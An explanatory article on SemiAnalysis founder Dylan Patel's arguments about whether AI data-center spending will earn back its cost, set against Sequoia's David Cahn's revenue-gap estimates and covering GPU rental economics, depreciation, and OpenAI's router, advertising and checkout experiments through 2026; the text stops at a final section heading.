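# SemiAnalysis and Dylan Patel on whether AI spending will earn a return

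## SemiAnalysis and the revenue question that Sequoia posed

SemiAnalysis is a San Francisco research firm that studies the supply chain for computer chips and artificial intelligence, from the machines that make the chips to the AI models that run on them. Since 2024 its founder, Dylan Patel, has been prominent in a debate among investors over whether the companies building AI data centers will ever earn back what they spend on them. Their spending on chips, servers and data centers is called capital expenditure, or capex, because these are long-lived assets. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, which build their own data centers.

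In June 2024, David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated that one year of AI capex, at the pace then implied by forecasts of Nvidia's chip sales, would need $600 billion of revenue to pay for itself. Even on generous assumptions, he could find only about $100 billion. Patel has generally defended the spending, while criticizing parts of it.

### A research firm and its customers

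Patel started SemiAnalysis alone in 2020. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said he had grown up in a motel that his parents ran, moderated online forums about computer hardware from the age of 12, and worked for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small risk firm. By the time of the interview, he employed 90 people, including many engineers and many former hedge fund staff. SemiAnalysis says its newsletter has more than 318,000 subscribers. Most pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on reporting by the technology outlet The Information.

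The firm earns more from the research and data it sells to startups, investment firms and teams inside big technology companies, including Nvidia. SemiAnalysis expected total revenue above $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. It sells "industry models", which are detailed workbooks of estimates and forecasts. Investors, corporate finance teams, software companies and policy makers buy one of these, the *Tokenomics Model*, to learn which AI businesses earn a return on their spending on computing power. SemiAnalysis also sells consulting and technical due diligence, the checks an investor makes before committing money.

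The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the question it answers. The companies it writes about are often its clients, Wallstreetcn reported. Some also supply computing power for InferenceX, its free public benchmark of how fast and cheaply different chips run AI models. Patel told Sequoia Capital that CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had all contributed, and he valued the donated hardware at more than $50 million. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, also commissioned SemiAnalysis to compare the cost of computing clusters from different providers. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* lists Nebius as the cheapest on all three workloads. SemiAnalysis also spends "a good amount of time" helping AI labs find chips to rent, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage*.

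Patel has stakes in about 20 startups, by Wallstreetcn's count. A former employee has sued him, alleging that Patel fired him for refusing to put internal information about Fluidstack, a cloud company for which Patel had raised money, into SemiAnalysis research. Patel has countersued and attributes the firing to misconduct at work. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that an investment fund bearing the firm's name filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2026. The firm became research partner to the fund manager Tema ETFs that year, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*.

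SemiAnalysis has safeguards against conflicts of interest. Under its published compliance policy, staff need approval before every trade and face restrictions on hundreds of chip and AI securities, and the firm issues no buy or sell ratings. When Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) rated the companies that rent out AI chips, they stated that client payments did not affect the ratings. Patel had invested in both Fluidstack, which received a Gold rating, and Prime Intellect, which received only Bronze. According to The Information's profile of Patel (2026), he published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips in March 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive had praised SemiAnalysis on stage.

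These cases are some evidence that Patel is willing to displease a single company. They are weaker evidence that he is impartial about whether AI spending as a whole will earn a return, because most of the firm's customers, and probably most of Patel's own holdings, benefit while the spending continues. But investors who buy forecasts lose money when the forecasts are wrong, and a hedge fund can profit from bad news as well as good. These incentives are a reason to check his figures but not to dismiss them.

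### How a chip earns its money back

Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, chips that come mostly from Nvidia. The buyer may be a hyperscaler or a neocloud, a newer company such as CoreWeave that mainly rents out AI chips. The buyer installs the chips in servers, puts the servers in a building with power, cooling and networking, and then uses the computing time for its own products or rents it out by the GPU-hour.

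The renter is often a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It needs chips for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer requests. Inference uses computing time to process tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes, and developers usually charge by the token. Some customers pay this way, and others pay a monthly subscription. Software companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, buy tokens and resell them within their own products.

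Along this chain, one company's revenue is the next company's cost. Nvidia's sales are evidence that cloud companies want chips, and rental income is evidence that developers can afford to rent them, but a developer may be paying with its investors' money. Only the end user's payment brings in revenue from outside the chain. In its Tokenomics Model, SemiAnalysis treats the same sequence as a loop in which capex buys computing power, computing power produces tokens, tokens earn revenue, and the return on that revenue determines the next hardware order.

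A company that buys GPUs to rent out pays for them up front and earns the money back by the hour. Suppose a GPU, with its share of the server and the building, costs $40,000. Rented at $2 an hour for every hour of the year, it brings in $17,520 a year and recovers the initial cost in about two years and three months. Power, staff, interest and idle hours make that take longer. The total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything it costs to own and run a computing cluster over its life, including servers, building, power and financing. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model* compares that cost per GPU-hour with the rental price.

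Companies account for the delay through depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years they expect to use it. Servers that cost $60 billion add $10 billion a year to expenses over a six-year life and $12 billion over a five-year life. Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, expected the change to reduce operating income by about $700 million in 2025, according to remarks quoted by the business newsletter ARPU.

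Small changes of this kind matter because the rental business has thin margins. A GPU rental company has a gross margin of roughly 14% to 16% after labor, power and depreciation over five to six years, according to McKinsey figures cited by ARPU. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying the product. At a 15% margin, a 15% fall in the rental price would eliminate the gross profit. ARPU estimated that such margins imply a single-digit return on invested capital (ROIC), which is after-tax operating profit divided by invested capital.

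### Cahn's arithmetic

In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, Cahn estimated how much end users would have to pay, starting from Nvidia's sales. Nvidia was heading for $50 billion a year in GPU sales on a run-rate basis, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Cahn reckoned that for every dollar spent on a GPU, roughly another dollar went on the energy to run it, which brought the total to $100 billion. The businesses using the GPUs, such as Starbucks, Tesla or a new startup, also had to make money, and he assumed they needed a gross margin of 50%. At that margin costs are half of revenue, so $100 billion of costs requires $200 billion of revenue.

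In general form, if N is Nvidia's sales, s the GPU's share of data center cost and m the end user's gross margin, the revenue needed is

R = N ÷ (s × (1 − m)).

When s and m are both one half, R is four times N. Cahn left out any profit for the cloud company in the middle and noted that including it would raise the total.

Nine months later he repeated the calculation in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* and got $600 billion, which implies Nvidia revenue of about $150 billion a year. The $150 billion was a forecast, well above Nvidia's sales rate at the time. According to figures in Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year*, Nvidia had sold about $19 billion of data center GPUs in the first quarter of its fiscal year, or $76 billion at an annual rate.

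Against the revenue needed, Cahn credited the industry with revenue that it might plausibly earn.

| | September 2023 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's run-rate revenue | $50B | about $150B (implied) |
| Doubled for the rest of the data center | $100B | $300B |
| Doubled for the end user's 50% margin | $200B | $600B |
| Credit: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, $10B each | $40B | $40B |
| Credit: Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla, $5B each | $30B | $30B |
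| Credit: others | $1B (OpenAI) | about $30B (implied, for "a few more companies") |
| Hole | more than $125B | $500B |

The credits were deliberately high. Cahn called them "dummy assumptions" in 2023, and the actual sales he could point to were far smaller. OpenAI's revenue had reached $3.4 billion by June 2024, up from $1.6 billion in late 2023, and the other startups he had in mind each still had revenue below $100 million.

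The two doublings are the weaker part of the calculation. Some readers had challenged the first, and Cahn answered that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to analysts in October 2023. He also expanded the non-GPU half of the cost from energy alone to energy, buildings and backup generators. Patel has used cost shares of his own. The second doubling rests on a margin that Cahn simply assumed. The total depends heavily on both assumptions. If GPUs made up two-thirds of the cost and end users earned a 30% margin, $150 billion of Nvidia revenue would require about $320 billion in end-user revenue. If Cahn's two assumptions held and the cloud company also took a 30% margin, the requirement would be nearly $860 billion.

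In the 2023 essay, Cahn described the revenue needed as "lifetime revenue" for each year of capex, meaning what one year's purchases must bring in for as long as the chips are in use. Tom's Hardware instead treated the 2024 figure as annual, reporting that AI companies would have to earn about $600 billion per year.

The two readings can be reconciled only if the industry keeps buying chips at the forecast pace for as long as a chip lasts. If chips last four years and earn evenly, one year's purchases require $150 billion in revenue a year for four years. If the industry buys the same amount every year, the required revenue rises to $300 billion in the second year and $600 billion in the fourth, then stays there. The annual figure is right from that point on, but it was wrong for 2024, when most of those chips were not yet installed.

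Cahn's calculation has the same mismatch, since he subtracted the annual revenue he credited from a lifetime requirement. If the chips last four years and we accept his credits of about $100 billion a year, a single year's purchases would have fallen short by $50 billion a year. The $500 billion hole opens if the buying continues and revenue does not grow. Cahn's question was therefore about growth, and a defender of the spending could answer it by showing that revenue would arrive within the life of the chips.

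### Railroads, rents and depreciation

Many readers had responded to the 2023 essay by arguing that buying GPUs is like building railroads, where the tracks come first and the trains and towns follow. Cahn agreed with much of this, but he thought the comparison left out how the owners of the tracks make money.

A railroad between San Francisco and Los Angeles has something close to a monopoly, because there is room for only so many tracks. But Cahn compared GPU rental to airlines. An hour on one company's GPU is much like an hour on another's, and new clouds kept entering the market. Once a company has bought its chips, renting them out for anything above the cost of power and staff is better than leaving them idle. With enough competitors and spare capacity, the price gradually falls towards that running cost, and nobody recovers the purchase price.

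SemiAnalysis had seen the same crowding. In *GPU Cloud Economics Explained*, Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote that they had seen proposals for debt or equity from more than a dozen GPU clouds in a year. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* described how rents for the H100, the Nvidia chip at the center of the boom, began at about $4.70 an hour, rose above $8 and then fell towards $2. By March 2025 Patel and colleagues were calling GPU rental a buyers' market and pointing out that they had predicted it in December 2023. Patel and Cahn were close to agreement on this point. Rents rose again, however, after October 2025.

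Cahn next replied that railroads had ruined many of the people who paid for them. He cited *The Engines That Move Markets*, a history of technology investing, as showing that speculative booms destroy a lot of capital even when the technology succeeds. He added that it is hard to pick winners in advance but easier to pick losers, such as the canals in the case of railroads.

Cahn's last reply was about depreciation. Railroad track laid this year is not much worse than track laid four years from now, but chips improve quickly. Nvidia had announced that its next chip, the B100, would perform 2.5 times better for 25% more money, which is twice the computing power per dollar. The owner of an H100 would then have to compete with newcomers who had paid half as much for the same computing power. Cahn thought buyers were overestimating what an H100 would be worth in three or four years. His argument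 assumes that enough new chips reach the market to set the price. In a shortage, old chips can hold their value. Little market evidence was available to settle the question even in 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* found that lenders still had no good reference for the resale price of a used GPU.

Cahn still expected AI to create a huge amount of economic value and thought it might define a generation. He argued that overbuilding would lower the price of computing, which would help startups. That view suited his employer, which invests in startups, and in both essays he invited founders to get in touch. Tom's Hardware speculated that a collapse might lead to a global economic crisis, but Cahn predicted that if he was right, the harm would fall primarily on investors.

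## 2024: Patel's case that spending could run ahead of revenue

On October 2, 2024, just over three months after Cahn's second essay, Dylan Patel appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast with Jon Y, who makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel about semiconductors and business history. In a segment titled "Are we financing an AI bubble?", the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked how much revenue the AI industry would need by 2025 to keep growing. The question was close to Cahn's, although Dylan Patel didn't name Cahn or Sequoia in his answer. He said the amount of revenue didn't matter, and Jon Y disagreed.

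Patel thought AI companies would eventually need revenue, but that investors would pay for the construction in the meantime. He also thought people were comparing revenue with the wrong year's spending.

### Patel's cost share in Cahn's formula

Earlier in the conversation, Patel had broken down the cost of owning an H100 cluster over several years, including financing and operation. He put servers at 75% to 80% of the total, then gave a rougher split of 80% for GPUs, 10% for the data center and 10% for power. Cahn, like Nvidia, had put GPUs at 50%.

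Cahn's formula divides chip spending by this share, so a higher share lowers the revenue requirement. Neither man made the following calculation, but it uses only their numbers. If $150 billion of chips is 80% of the total cost, that total is $187.5 billion instead of $300 billion. Doubling it to account for the end user's 50% margin gives a revenue requirement of $375 billion instead of $600 billion.

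The true reduction is probably smaller, because the price of a server also covers memory, storage, other parts and the server maker's margin. If Nvidia's products made up 80% of that price, and servers made up 80% of the total cost, Nvidia's share of the total would be 64% and the requirement about $470 billion. Patel also assumed that the buyer already had a data center at ordinary rates, whereas Cahn counted buildings and backup generators.

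Changing the cost share alone cannot close the gap. Even if chips were the entire cost, spending $150 billion on them would require $300 billion of revenue at Cahn's margin, three times the roughly $100 billion he credited to the industry. Patel therefore also needed an argument about timing to defend the spending.

### Revenue that arrives two years later

Patel described a cluster that Microsoft or OpenAI paid about $10 billion for in 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI would train a model on it in mid-2024, release the model at the end of the year and earn most of the revenue in 2025 and 2026. On this schedule, revenue in those two years has to justify only the $10 billion. The much larger sums that companies spend in 2025 and 2026 don't need to pay off until later in the decade. He cited GPT-4 as a precedent, saying it had cost about $500 million to train and had brought in billions in recurring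 revenue.

The faster spending grows, the more a lag distorts the comparison. Suppose that each dollar of spending eventually brings in r dollars of revenue, all of it L years later, and that spending multiplies by g every year. Then

this year's revenue ÷ this year's spending = r ÷ g^L.

If spending triples every year, the lag is two years and each dollar eventually brings in two, then current revenue is only 2/9, or 22%, of current spending. If each dollar eventually brings in just 50 cents, the figure is about 6%. Revenue falls far short of spending in both cases, but only the first business could make money. Patel was therefore right that the 2024 gap could not settle whether the spending would earn a return. But knowing the lag only helps determine when to look for the revenue, and does not show that it will come.

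A year later, in September 2025, Patel put OpenAI's run-rate revenue at about $15 billion to $16 billion in a podcast interview, Invest Like The Best's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout*. That is more than the cluster's $10 billion cost. However, OpenAI had to pay for staff and inference out of that revenue, and by then it was also using newer and larger clusters, whose cost belongs in the comparison.

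The blog post *AI Capex Arms Race* gives a rough estimate of $40 billion to $60 billion in direct AI revenue industry-wide in 2025, against about $300 billion of AI capex, or about one dollar of revenue for every six of capex. Patel's method would instead compare that revenue with the purchases of 2023, for which Cahn had calculated a lifetime revenue requirement of $200 billion. Revenue of $50 billion a year for four years would just meet that requirement. But this credits all of the revenue to the 2023 chips and none to the much larger purchases of 2024 and 2025, many of which were already in use. The lag between spending and revenue explains part of the gap, and closing the rest depended on further growth.

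Dwarkesh Patel accepted the lag but said that GPT-4 had taken 100 times the investment of GPT-3 and GPT-5 would need another factor of 100, so revenue would also have to rise exponentially. Starting from $500 million, one hundredfold increase leads to $50 billion and the next to $5 trillion. Dylan Patel's figures implied a smaller increase. He thought OpenAI was building a model that would cost roughly the $10 billion to $13 billion it had raised, which is at least 20 times the cost of GPT-4. Even with a lag of a few years, each model would still have to earn back its full cost.

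Jon Y thought the spending could not last unless money came in from somewhere. He wanted to see an opportunity as large as the smartphone, and noted that even smartphones had not driven the chip industry to grow this fast. He thought the industry had already covered 2024 and 2025, and that the critical point would come in 2026 or 2027, when chip manufacturers would need convincing that the demand was real. He also said Patel's whole case would be void if GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released, failed to impress people.

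Patel expected GPT-5 to be very good. He pointed to GPT-4o, which was much smaller and cheaper to run than GPT-4, and reasoned that a large model built with the same methods would be a big advance. GPT-5 got a mixed reception when it came out in August 2025, but AI spending kept rising.

That outcome fits another part of Patel's answer. He said it would be enough if the last large round of capex had made sense for the leading company, or if that company could persuade people to fund the next round, perhaps even with a misleading demonstration. A company that meets only the second condition can keep building, but it has not earned a return, and its new investors, like its old ones, don't know whether it will.

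In BG2's *AI Semiconductor Landscape feat. Dylan Patel* (2024), a December podcast with the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner, Patel said that the big companies had firm plans to spend much more in 2025 and that the "reckoning" would come in 2026. If models had stopped improving by then, he expected a large shakeout. One of the hosts answered that it depended on revenue, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told them a week earlier that he would buy chips in proportion to the revenue he expected from them. Patel largely agreed but maintained that companies were spending ahead of that revenue.

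### Rising returns at the big technology companies

Dylan Patel argued that AI spending had already been fruitful, pointing out that return on invested capital had risen since 2022 at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When Dwarkesh Patel asked whether he meant the return on AI in particular, Dylan Patel said he meant the return for each company as a whole, and conceded that other factors were involved.

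A company's overall ROIC can rise while its AI investment earns nothing. A company with $100 billion of invested capital and $25 billion of annual operating profit has an ROIC of 25%, ignoring tax. Suppose it buys $20 billion of AI servers, which bring in no revenue and add $4 billion a year of depreciation. If it also cuts $12 billion from its other costs that year, its profit rises to $33 billion and its ROIC to about 28%.

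Something similar was happening at Google. In Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), the finance chief, Ruth Porat, attributed the roughly 40% operating margin of Google's main business to cost reductions and strong search revenue. The company's headcount had fallen over the year. Porat also warned that depreciation would rise in the next quarter because of investment in servers and data centers, so the profits Patel was citing did not yet reflect the full cost of what the company had bought. Patel's choice of starting year also helps his case, because profits at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had all fallen in 2022.

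Patel's best example was Meta's advertising, where better AI can raise revenue without a new product. Cahn's tally of new AI revenue could easily leave out a gain like that. But Patel did not say how much of Meta's improvement came from AI, and Jon Y called the whole comparison "super messy". The rise in ROIC is good evidence that these companies could afford the spending, but very weak evidence of what the spending earned.

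### Pascal's wager

Patel explained why executives kept spending by comparing their position to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safer because being wrong about it is much worse for a disbeliever than for a believer. An executive who spends too much on AI wastes some money, but one who spends too little may lose the company's place in the industry if a competitor succeeds. His explanation did not depend on returns.

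Patel first attributed this reasoning to Nadella, "word for word", and then to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai did say on Alphabet's call that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". A Barclays analyst had asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year, and what return on invested capital Alphabet expected. Pichai gave no figure for the return, but said that if Alphabet did overinvest, it could use the infrastructure elsewhere in its business.

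The wager can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that AI transforms the business, D the damage from being left behind if it does, and W the money wasted if it does not. Investing is the better choice when

p × D > (1 − p) × W.

In the December interview, Patel said that overspending by $20 billion or $50 billion would anger shareholders but that a company could survive it. If W is $50 billion and D is $1 trillion, investing is worthwhile whenever p is above about 5%, so an executive could be right to spend the money even while believing it would probably be wasted.

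Patel also said a company can limit the waste by committing early to buildings and power connections, which take years to arrange but make up a small part of the cost, and deciding about the chips later. If AI disappoints, the company has more data center space than it needs for three to five years, but it has not bought the chips to fill it.

Cahn did not dispute this account of the executives' motives. In Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, he considered a company that had no competitors and knew AI would be as important as the internet. He thought it would build slowly, wait for some revenue and adapt its designs as the technology changed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google were building faster because they were defending their shares of a $250 billion cloud market, and each increase in spending by one pushed the others to respond. Cahn accepted that overbuilding might be "perfectly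 rational" for them.

But a choice that is rational for each company can still lose money for all of them. Most of D is business that would go to a competitor, so the industry as a whole earns nothing extra by preventing that loss. One of the BG2 hosts said companies are more likely to overshoot when they spend to prevent it. Jon Y added that if the bubble burst, each of the chief executives would lose their job. Patel thought that failing to invest and then losing would be much worse. Because the wager is a convincing explanation of the capex, the capex is weak evidence that executives expect a good return.

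### Profits, debt and OpenAI's next round

Patel thought this boom was safer than earlier ones because the most profitable companies in history were paying for it. It was also "not debt financed yet", whereas companies had borrowed heavily in the 1990s. He also thought there was plenty of money still to come. By his estimate, private investors had put $55 billion to $60 billion into AI so far that year, compared with about $150 billion a year during the dot-com bubble.

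That comparison leaves out most of the money. Patel expected Microsoft's own capex to reach about $80 billion the following year, with another $20 billion through Oracle and CoreWeave and $10 billion through data center partners. The total, about $110 billion for one company, was nearly twice his figure for all private investment in AI.

He was broadly right about debt in 2024, at least for the hyperscalers. Some neoclouds were already borrowing, and in December he named CoreWeave as an exception, though it was backed by Microsoft's contracts. The source of the money makes a big difference to who gets hurt if an investment fails. A company that spends its own profits can write off the loss, while one that has borrowed may go bankrupt and lose its lenders' money. The source does not affect whether the chips earn back their cost. The hyperscalers' reliance on their own profits also did not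 last. In 2026 Patel told Sequoia Capital that Google had raised outside capital and that Meta had announced plans to do so.

Even in 2024, Microsoft was taking on what Patel called "immense credit risk" by signing contracts for data centers that OpenAI could not yet pay for. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, Cahn similarly described Big Tech companies as absorbing the risk that demand would fall short so that their suppliers did not have to.

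Patel said OpenAI would have to raise $50 billion to $100 billion to pay its share, and he predicted that it would do so in late 2024 or early 2025. When Jon Y asked if he was kidding, Patel replied that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a gift for raising money and was already talking to sovereign wealth funds, Saudi Arabia and a Canadian pension fund.

OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024), published the same day as the interview, announced that the company had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. O'Brien's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (2024) called it one of the biggest fundraising rounds in US history. At the end of March 2025, OpenAI announced a far larger round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which was to pay in stages. The two rounds come to about $47 billion, slightly below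 the bottom of Patel's range, and OpenAI had yet to receive most of the second. Patel's forecast was too high and too early, but it was still a better guide than Jon Y's disbelief, since almost nobody had raised private money on this scale before.

### What a bubble leaves behind

Dylan Patel was not much troubled by the word "bubble", since he saw bubbles as how real things get built. Dwarkesh Patel mentioned the dot-com companies that went bankrupt after laying the infrastructure for the web. Cahn had conceded much the same about railroads, but objected that chips lose value much faster than tracks.

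Patel's own cost figures strengthen that objection, because the data center itself accounts for only about 10% of the cost of an AI cluster. Patel still expected older chips to stay useful alongside new ones, for example by generating and checking training data. He also expected demand for power equipment to revive manufacturers that had gone years without growth. Cahn was less sure about the chips, and wondered what big technology companies would do with clusters of 25,000 or 50,000 GPUs once everyone had clusters of 100,000.

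Jon Y doubted that the benefits always come. He said investors had put immense sums into optical technology and MEMS, which are tiny mechanical devices made with chip-manufacturing methods, in the 1990s because they expected the fiber boom to continue. The money stopped in 2002 or 2003, and neither field had recovered. He said a crash could stall AI for two decades in the same way. Patel agreed that this was possible but pointed out that shares in Lumen, which was laying fiber between Microsoft's data centers, had recently quadrupled. When Jon Y asked how the shares had done between 2002 and 2024, Patel called their performance "horrible."

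## 2025: Advertising to free users and contracts signed before the revenue

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Jon Y had said that Patel's whole case depended on the model being good, but it disappointed many of ChatGPT's heaviest users. Six days after the release, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that OpenAI had instead aimed it at the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT without paying. ChatGPT had risen from outside the 100 most visited websites in November 2023 to fifth. Most websites of that size make their money from advertising. If ChatGPT could do the same, OpenAI would gain a large new source of revenue without persuading anyone to subscribe.

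### What a question is worth

With GPT-5, OpenAI put several models behind ChatGPT's single text box and used a router, software that chooses a model for each message. The router sent most questions to a fast, cheap model and harder ones to a "thinking" model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and so uses many more tokens. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as which answers people preferred. Doug and colleagues thought OpenAI needed to add only one more, the commercial value of the query.

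SemiAnalysis started by comparing the costs of search engines and chatbots. A search engine is expensive to build, but each additional search costs almost nothing and returns much the same kind of results page. A chatbot's costs vary by question, because more computing tends to produce a better answer. OpenAI therefore had a reason to spend more on the questions from which it could earn more.

Their example of a commercially worthless query was "Why is the sky blue?" The router could send it to a small model that answers without reasoning or looking anything up, for about the cost of a web search. Their example of a valuable query was a request for the best local lawyer for a drunk-driving charge. Search advertisers already pay some of their highest prices per click for those words. ChatGPT might spend $50 of computing on asking about the incident, researching local lawyers, allowing for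 the user's budget and contacting several firms. The lawyer would pay for the introduction because the case is worth thousands of dollars.

Doug and colleagues did not say how often such a query would have to end in a sale. If a fraction c of these users hire a lawyer through ChatGPT, and the lawyer pays a fee F each time, OpenAI covers its computing when

c × F ≥ $50.

To recover $50 spent on each user, the platform needs one user in 20 to hire a lawyer if its fee is $1,000, one in ten if it is $500 and one in five if it is $250. On a $5,000 case, a $500 fee would be a take rate (the share of a sale that the platform keeps) of 10%. These hiring rates are plausible among people who have just been arrested, but less so if the router also spends $50 on each student or curious user. Lawyers are also an awkward example because US legal ethics rules generally stop them from paying for recommendations,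 although they can pay for advertising.

Most purchases justify far less computing. A 5% fee on a $100 grocery order is $5, so even if half of the users who ask about dinner place an order, OpenAI can spend no more than $2.50 on each request.

Doug and colleagues thought display ads were unlikely, partly because such ads were not going well at Perplexity, an AI search company. They expected OpenAI to take a cut of purchases instead. It might begin with affiliate fees, which a shop pays when a recommendation leads to a sale, and later have ChatGPT book flights and order groceries itself. They admitted this was very far off, but expected companies to join quickly.

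Their best evidence was a hire at OpenAI and Sam Altman's comments. In May the company had hired Fidji Simo, who had helped Facebook make money from its mobile users, to run its applications business. Altman had once called advertising a "last resort", but was now open to a flat fee on transactions. The last part of the article is behind a paywall.

### Two objections to the router

*Why are people excited about the GPT-5 router?*, from the newsletter 12 Grams of Carbon, agreed that OpenAI had to earn money from its free users but questioned why the router mattered. Older versions of ChatGPT already passed requests for pictures to a separate image model, and programmers had been chaining models this way for years, although Doug and colleagues had written that ChatGPT had no way to tell queries apart before the router. The post also argued that Anthropic, with far fewer users, had the better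 business for now, because programmers, unlike consumers, will pay for what they use.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of AI companies' finances, disputed the savings in *How Does GPT-5 Work?* He cited a source at an infrastructure provider who said the new ChatGPT could use more than twice as many tokens per query. Each model starts with a long set of hidden instructions. If these always come first, a company can process them once and store the result, which is called caching. Zitron wrote that OpenAI could no longer cache the instructions because the router had to process the user's message before them.

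A router can instead read the message, choose a model and then place the message after that model's stored instructions. Switching models mid-conversation does waste some work, because one model cannot reuse what another has stored. Zitron may still be right about how OpenAI had built its system, but his account depends on one unnamed source.

Doug and colleagues' own figures suggested a simpler reason for costs to rise, which was that more free users were using thinking models. More than 99% of free users had never tried one, but the number using them rose sevenfold on GPT-5's first day.

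Many of these users disliked the router from the start, Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* shows that subscribers with access to the model picker could still turn on the switching in a later version.

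In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a "Think" button for harder questions (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). The button makes Luna reason for longer but does not switch to a stronger model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Giving every free user a cheap answer is nearly the opposite of spending $50 to find the right answer.

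### The ads that arrived

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on January 16, 2026, five weeks after removing the router for free users. The announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), carried Simo's name. The test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Labeled ads appear below ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI says advertisers cannot influence the answers. OpenAI excluded sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

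OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company picks an ad by comparing what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Doug and colleagues had predicted this judgment of commercial intent, but 12 Grams of Carbon was right that OpenAI could make it without a router for free users.

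The advertising business had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue by August 31, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In most campaigns by then, advertisers either paid by the click or used bids aimed at results such as sales. OpenAI cited one online shop that had earned three times what it spent on ads. But a few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported.

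In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She warned that the higher figure was extrapolated from a single peak shopping day, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026). The $2 billion figure is therefore the better guide, and it is about 4% of OpenAI's total run-rate revenue, which was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

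OpenAI had projected advertising revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis by Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. With about 900 million users, that is close to $2 billion in 2026 and more than $13 billion in 2030. Even with a run rate of $2 billion in November, the total for 2026 will be a little under $1 billion if revenue grew steadily between the figures OpenAI gave.

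Sevilla and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on computing for free users in 2025. A full year of ads would not cover that cost, even at the Cyber Monday rate. At $15 a user, ads would bring in three times the cost, so the case for advertising now depends on growth that OpenAI has projected but not yet achieved.

Purchases inside ChatGPT went worse. In autumn 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people pay a shop without leaving the conversation. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) says shops still handled delivery, returns and customer support. OpenAI planned to keep a cut of each sale, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026), so Instant Checkout was a direct test of the take rate.

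OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). The Information reported that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there. The president of the shopping platform Shopify said only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shoppers now pay in a retailer's own app or on its website.

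So few shops took part that the trial is weak evidence about whether people would let a chatbot buy things for them if they could buy almost anything. The low turnout does count against the prediction that companies would rush to join. Five months before the announcement, Doug and colleagues correctly predicted that OpenAI would earn money from its free users, but they were wrong about how, since OpenAI now sells the kind of paid placement they had thought unlikely.

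### Microsoft slows down and Oracle steps in

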